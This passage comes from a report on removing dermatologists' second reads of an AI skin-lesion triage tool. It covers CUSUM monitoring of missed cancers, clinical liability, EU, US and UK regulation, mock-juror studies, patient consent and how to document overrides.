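Birmingham is one of the largest trusts in England, but even there it could take most of a decade to confirm that missed melanomas had doubled. The hospital would have changed its software several times by then. Detecting the problem in time to act requires pooling data across trusts.

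These times are also too optimistic, because they assume that every missed cancer is discovered immediately. If only half are ever traced to the original discharge, the waits double. The months or years before a patient returns add to the wait, and pooling doesn't shorten them.

NICE's duty to generate evidence therefore has a serious weakness. As Skin Analytics explains, it falls on the company alone, and hospitals needn't take part unless they have agreed to. NHS England says trusts should collect data with the company, and it promised an independent group to advise on what to collect. A regional contract could go further and make follow-up data a condition of using DERM autonomously.

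The miss rate can double without DERM getting worse. If cancer became twice as common among the lesions GPs refer, the miss rate would roughly double at the same sensitivity. Whoever monitors the data should therefore track prevalence too.

### When to bring the review back

A service needs to agree in advance which results will make it restore the second read. Without this *stopping rule*, people tend to explain away each missed cancer separately. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the company's data are late or unlikely to answer its questions, and the company must report new safety concerns. But NICE sets no miss rate at which hospitals should stop autonomous use.

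The alarm at 16 missed cancers is designed for a single check. A service that applied a test like this every month would get many more false alarms, because each check is another chance to be unlucky. A running tally, which statisticians call a *CUSUM*, avoids this. Suppose a group of hospitals normally expects two missed cancers a month:

1. Start the tally at 0.
2. Each month, add 0.69 for every missed cancer and subtract 2.
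3. If the tally falls below 0, reset it to 0.
4. If it reaches 4, restore the second read.

The rule uses 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because it is designed to detect a doubling of the rate. In a normal month the tally falls by about 0.6, so it stays near 0. If the rate doubles to four a month, the tally rises by nearly 0.8 a month and reaches 4 after about five months. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospitals can choose the limit by simulating the tally at both the normal and doubled rates.

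Some problems shouldn't wait for the tally.

| What the service finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| **One missed cancer** | Investigate it, but continue |
| **Repeated exclusion or photography errors at one site** | Restore the second read there until staff fix them |
| **The tally reaches its limit** | Restore the second read wherever that version is in use |
| **A new version clears cancers that the old one flagged** | Keep the old version |
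| **Follow-up data stop arriving** | Restore the second read until they resume |

The last row may seem harsh, but a service with no follow-up data would report no missed cancers however many there were.

Bringing the review back also requires dermatologists to do it. In the South East, a second read of every discharge would mean about 33,000 reads a year, or more than 800 sessions of forty cases each. At the company's price of £17 a read, this would cost around £560,000 a year. If trusts have already given the reviewing dermatologists' hours to other clinics, they may be reluctant to declare that the limit has been reached. The contract should therefore reserve the readers, or the money to hire them, before the first patient is discharged without a clinician's review.

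## Who is responsible when an output is followed or overridden

Removing the dermatologist's second read changes who answers for a missed cancer, as well as how many cancers the service misses. If a hospital keeps the second read and still misses a melanoma, a dermatologist has agreed with the AI's "benign" result and may have to explain why, whereas no dermatologist was involved if the hospital has dropped it.

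### Who may be liable

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes these elements for the US and Germany, and English law has the same ones. A careless decision that injures nobody rarely leads to a claim, and an injury isn't enough if the care was reasonable.

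| What the clinician does | Result for the patient | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows a right output** | Correct care | Normally nobody |
| **Follows a wrong output** | A missed cancer or a needless procedure | The clinician, if a careful colleague would have noticed the error; the hospital, if it trained staff badly or misused the software; the manufacturer, if the software was defective |
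| **Overrides a right output** | The same harms, although the software was correct | Mainly the clinician; the hospital too, if it gave her too little time or information |
| **Overrides a wrong output** | Correct care | Normally nobody |

Developers may be hard to hold responsible in practice. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold them responsible. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that manufacturers often disclaim the legal risk that clinicians carry.

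An English patient who sues over NHS hospital care normally sues the trust, not the doctor. The court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision as proper. A dermatologist who agreed to discharge a patient with an ordinary-looking mole and no worrying history could easily meet that standard, even if the mole later proved to be a melanoma.

Under autonomous use, the patient would have to seek redress from the hospital or Skin Analytics. Fault would be easy to judge if a healthcare assistant photographed the wrong mole or overlooked an exclusion. It would be harder to judge if DERM labelled a good photograph of an eligible melanoma "benign". Skin Analytics set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas, so an occasional miss doesn't by itself prove a defect. If the hospital also followed its procedures, the patient could be seriously harmed without anyone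 having been negligent. A hospital that drops the second read should therefore agree with the company in advance on who will compensate such patients.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text on human oversight. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

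- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every result. For remote biometric identification, it normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for medical devices. Autonomous discharge therefore seems compatible with Article 14 if somebody monitors the service and can recall patients or suspend it, although a court could disagree.

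The provision on automation bias is weak because awareness of the bias may not prevent it. Wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. The power to override DERM also does little to help a dermatologist who doesn't notice that the label is wrong.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rules could change again before then, because a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the existing device regulations the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. These rules don't bind English hospitals directly, but Skin Analytics will have to comply with them if it sells DERM in the EU.

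### What the American and British rules require

In the US, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US device regulator issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals;
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines;
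3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement;
4. let her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software like DERM fails the first condition. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that maps the structure of a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant.

The fourth condition depends on what the clinician can find out. The FDA recommends telling her which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how the developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, the program is a device because they don't disclose exactly which information it uses, how varied those cases were or what drove a particular recommendation.

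The FDA also considers the fourth condition unmet when a decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. A dermatologist with forty cases to review may not have time either, but the guidance addresses urgency, not workload.

A language model that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from typed notes might avoid device regulation if it meets all four conditions, but the same model would be a device if it analysed a photograph of the mole. If the model is not regulated as a device, the law relies heavily on the doctor to catch mistakes that a regulator might otherwise have looked for.

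British device rules don't require a clinician to make the decision to discharge. DERM has a Class III CE mark, the highest risk class, and NHS England confirms that DERM's authorisation covers both automated use and use with a second read. The requirement for a human reader for some patients comes instead from NICE's conditions and NHS England's advice. The rules may become more specific, since the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

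### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. About 2,000 US adults each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

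Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US adults, 2020** | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
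| **US adults, 2023** | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **German adults** | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| **German physicians** | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Both studies emphasise how badly participants rated a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, but that doctor also departed from normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Among US adults, disagreement lowered the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a replication, and the overall pattern is the same, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. For German physicians judging doctors who gave the standard dose, the difference of 0.24 could be due to chance.

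All but one of the averages are also above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Participants generally thought that a reasonable doctor could have rejected the advice, even though doing so had harmed the patient.

Researchers found a larger penalty when they asked for verdicts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 adults. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when the story mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

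Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they had information about the AI's mistakes. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI is always right. This explanation fits better when the radiologist had contradicted the AI than when the two had agreed. When they had agreed, participants may have concluded that a bleed missed by a usually reliable system must have been hard to see.

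The order of reading also mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group gave 282 people a similar story in which the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. When he looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when he read it once without the AI and again with it. Recording an independent opinion seems to have removed most of the penalty for contradicting the AI.

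These participants read short summaries and didn't hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors. In England, a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury, so the German physicians may be a better guide than the American public. Tacconelli and colleagues found too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so real verdicts can't yet settle the matter. Lawsuits can take years to follow a new technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

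### The pressure to agree

A dermatologist who thinks a "melanoma" label is a false alarm has a selfish reason to accept it. She will get no credit for rejecting it correctly, but if the lesion turns out to be cancer, the records will show that the software flagged it and she sent the patient home. Yet 325 of the 383 flagged lesions in the table of 1,000 were not cancer. If fear of a lawsuit stopped her from ever rejecting a flag, her review would spare none of those patients an appointment.

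The brain-bleed verdicts give a rough idea of how far this fear might distort her judgement. When an AI had found the bleed, the radiologist's chance of losing rose by about a third, from 56% to 75%. If a dermatologist weighed missed cancers only by her own chance of losing in court, the same increase would lower a 3% action threshold to about 2.3% for flagged lesions, even though the patient's interests would not justify the change.

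When the label is "benign", agreeing with the software gives the clinician some cover if the patient turns out to have cancer. Calling the patient in is safer still for the clinician, because few people sue over an unnecessary appointment. Defensive doctors would therefore see more patients whichever label DERM gave. This may be one reason Birmingham's readers overturned more than a third of DERM's discharges.

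Even a doctor worried only about lawsuits shouldn't always defer to the AI. Tobia and colleagues point out that they measured the risk of liability after a patient had been harmed. If a doctor is confident that the advice would harm her patient, rejecting it makes a lawsuit less likely in the first place.

### Is the clinician a real safeguard?

In the BMJ in May 2026, Toro-Tobon argued that "clinician in the loop" is a flawed answer to the problem of AI errors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, an idea borrowed from engineering. It assumes that clinicians who already lack time and attention can catch the mistakes of systems whose reasoning they can't inspect. When clinicians miss a mistake, responsibility falls on them instead of the developers.

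The argument overstates what the EU requires, since Article 14 calls for systems that people can oversee, not for approval of each output. But its main point is sound. Ten breast-screening readers had far lower median sensitivity when they worked with an AI that had missed cancers than when they worked alone. Medical Protection (2025) also warns against treating clinicians as the ultimate safeguard, though it defends them against claims and so has an interest in the matter. A policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared the approach to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper.

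Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen offer the best reply to this criticism, accepting much of it but disputing that review has to fail. Their commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, argues that a clinician can protect patients if she knows the system, has time to assess its output, and has the authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

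The dermatologist reviewing the woman's mole has the last two, because she can overturn the label before the discharge letter goes out. Her knowledge is incomplete, since DERM doesn't show how close the mole came to a threshold, and the time she has for each case depends on how many the hospital gives her. The hospital and Skin Analytics could fix both problems.

A safeguard can also be useful without being reliable enough to be the last one. Second readers in Birmingham found 11 cancers among the older DERM version's discharges. The hospital should plan around the share of cancers missed by the AI that its readers actually catch, rather than assume they catch them all.

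Each party should be responsible for what it can control. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers document the system's limits and test updates, hospitals train staff and monitor results, and clinicians interpret the output for their own patients. On this view, it would be unfair to blame a dermatologist for a fault that an update introduced and that she could not detect.

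### Consent and the right to ask for a human

NHS England recommends that hospitals obtain informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's pictures, and it has written a template form and leaflets for them to adapt. If DERM is used autonomously, a patient should know that a clinician may never look at her case, that about 4 in every 1,000 lesions DERM clears are cancers, and that DERM doesn't consider her family history. The woman whose brother had melanoma might well refuse. Her consent means little unless she can refuse and still see a dermatologist without losing her place in the queue.

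UK data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when an organisation makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means, and it restricts such decisions further when they use health data. Discharge from a cancer pathway probably counts as a significant decision. A hospital should therefore put a phone number in the discharge letter so that patients can ask for a clinician's review without waiting for the mole to change.

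In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight of AI necessary. But a colonoscopy needs a doctor anyway, so these patients weren't choosing between a quick automated answer and a longer wait for a person.

Disagreement between the clinician and the AI can upset patients. In a British project, a patient panel reviewed six imagined consultations about diabetes and pregnancy care. The panel said they wouldn't know whom to trust if the two disagreed, and some of their doubt was about the clinician. They also expected the clinician to be blamed if things went wrong, particularly if the clinician had rejected the AI's suggestion.

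A dermatologist can reduce this confusion by explaining why she disagrees with the software. "The software analyzed only the photograph, and I'm concerned about what you told me" is easier for a patient to accept than "The computer was wrong."

### What to record

Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. A record of an override should let another dermatologist reconstruct the decision without knowing how it turned out. It should contain:

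1. the label or score exactly as the software displayed it, with the version number;
2. the clinician's own opinion, recorded before she saw the output if the system allows it;
3. whether the patient, lesion and image met the conditions for using the software;
4. the evidence that outweighed the output, and whether the software or the GP had already taken it into account;
5. the decision, and what the patient was told and preferred;
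6. the final diagnosis, added later.

The computer can fill in the first item and record the time of each entry. The hospital should keep the published error rates for each software version, since mock jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI is used autonomously, no clinician writes a note, so the hospital needs to store the images, the exclusion checks, the consent form and the discharge letter.

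For the woman with the darkening mole, an adequate note could be quite short:

> I viewed the photographs before seeing the DERM result and thought the mole was probably benign. DERM version 5 classified it as benign. No exclusions apply. I phoned the patient. The mole has darkened further since the GP referral, a wider photograph shows it is unlike her other moles, and her brother had melanoma. DERM used none of this information. I estimate the risk of melanoma at more than 1%. I explained this to the patient, who prefers to be seen. I cancelled the discharge and booked an urgent face-to-face appointment.
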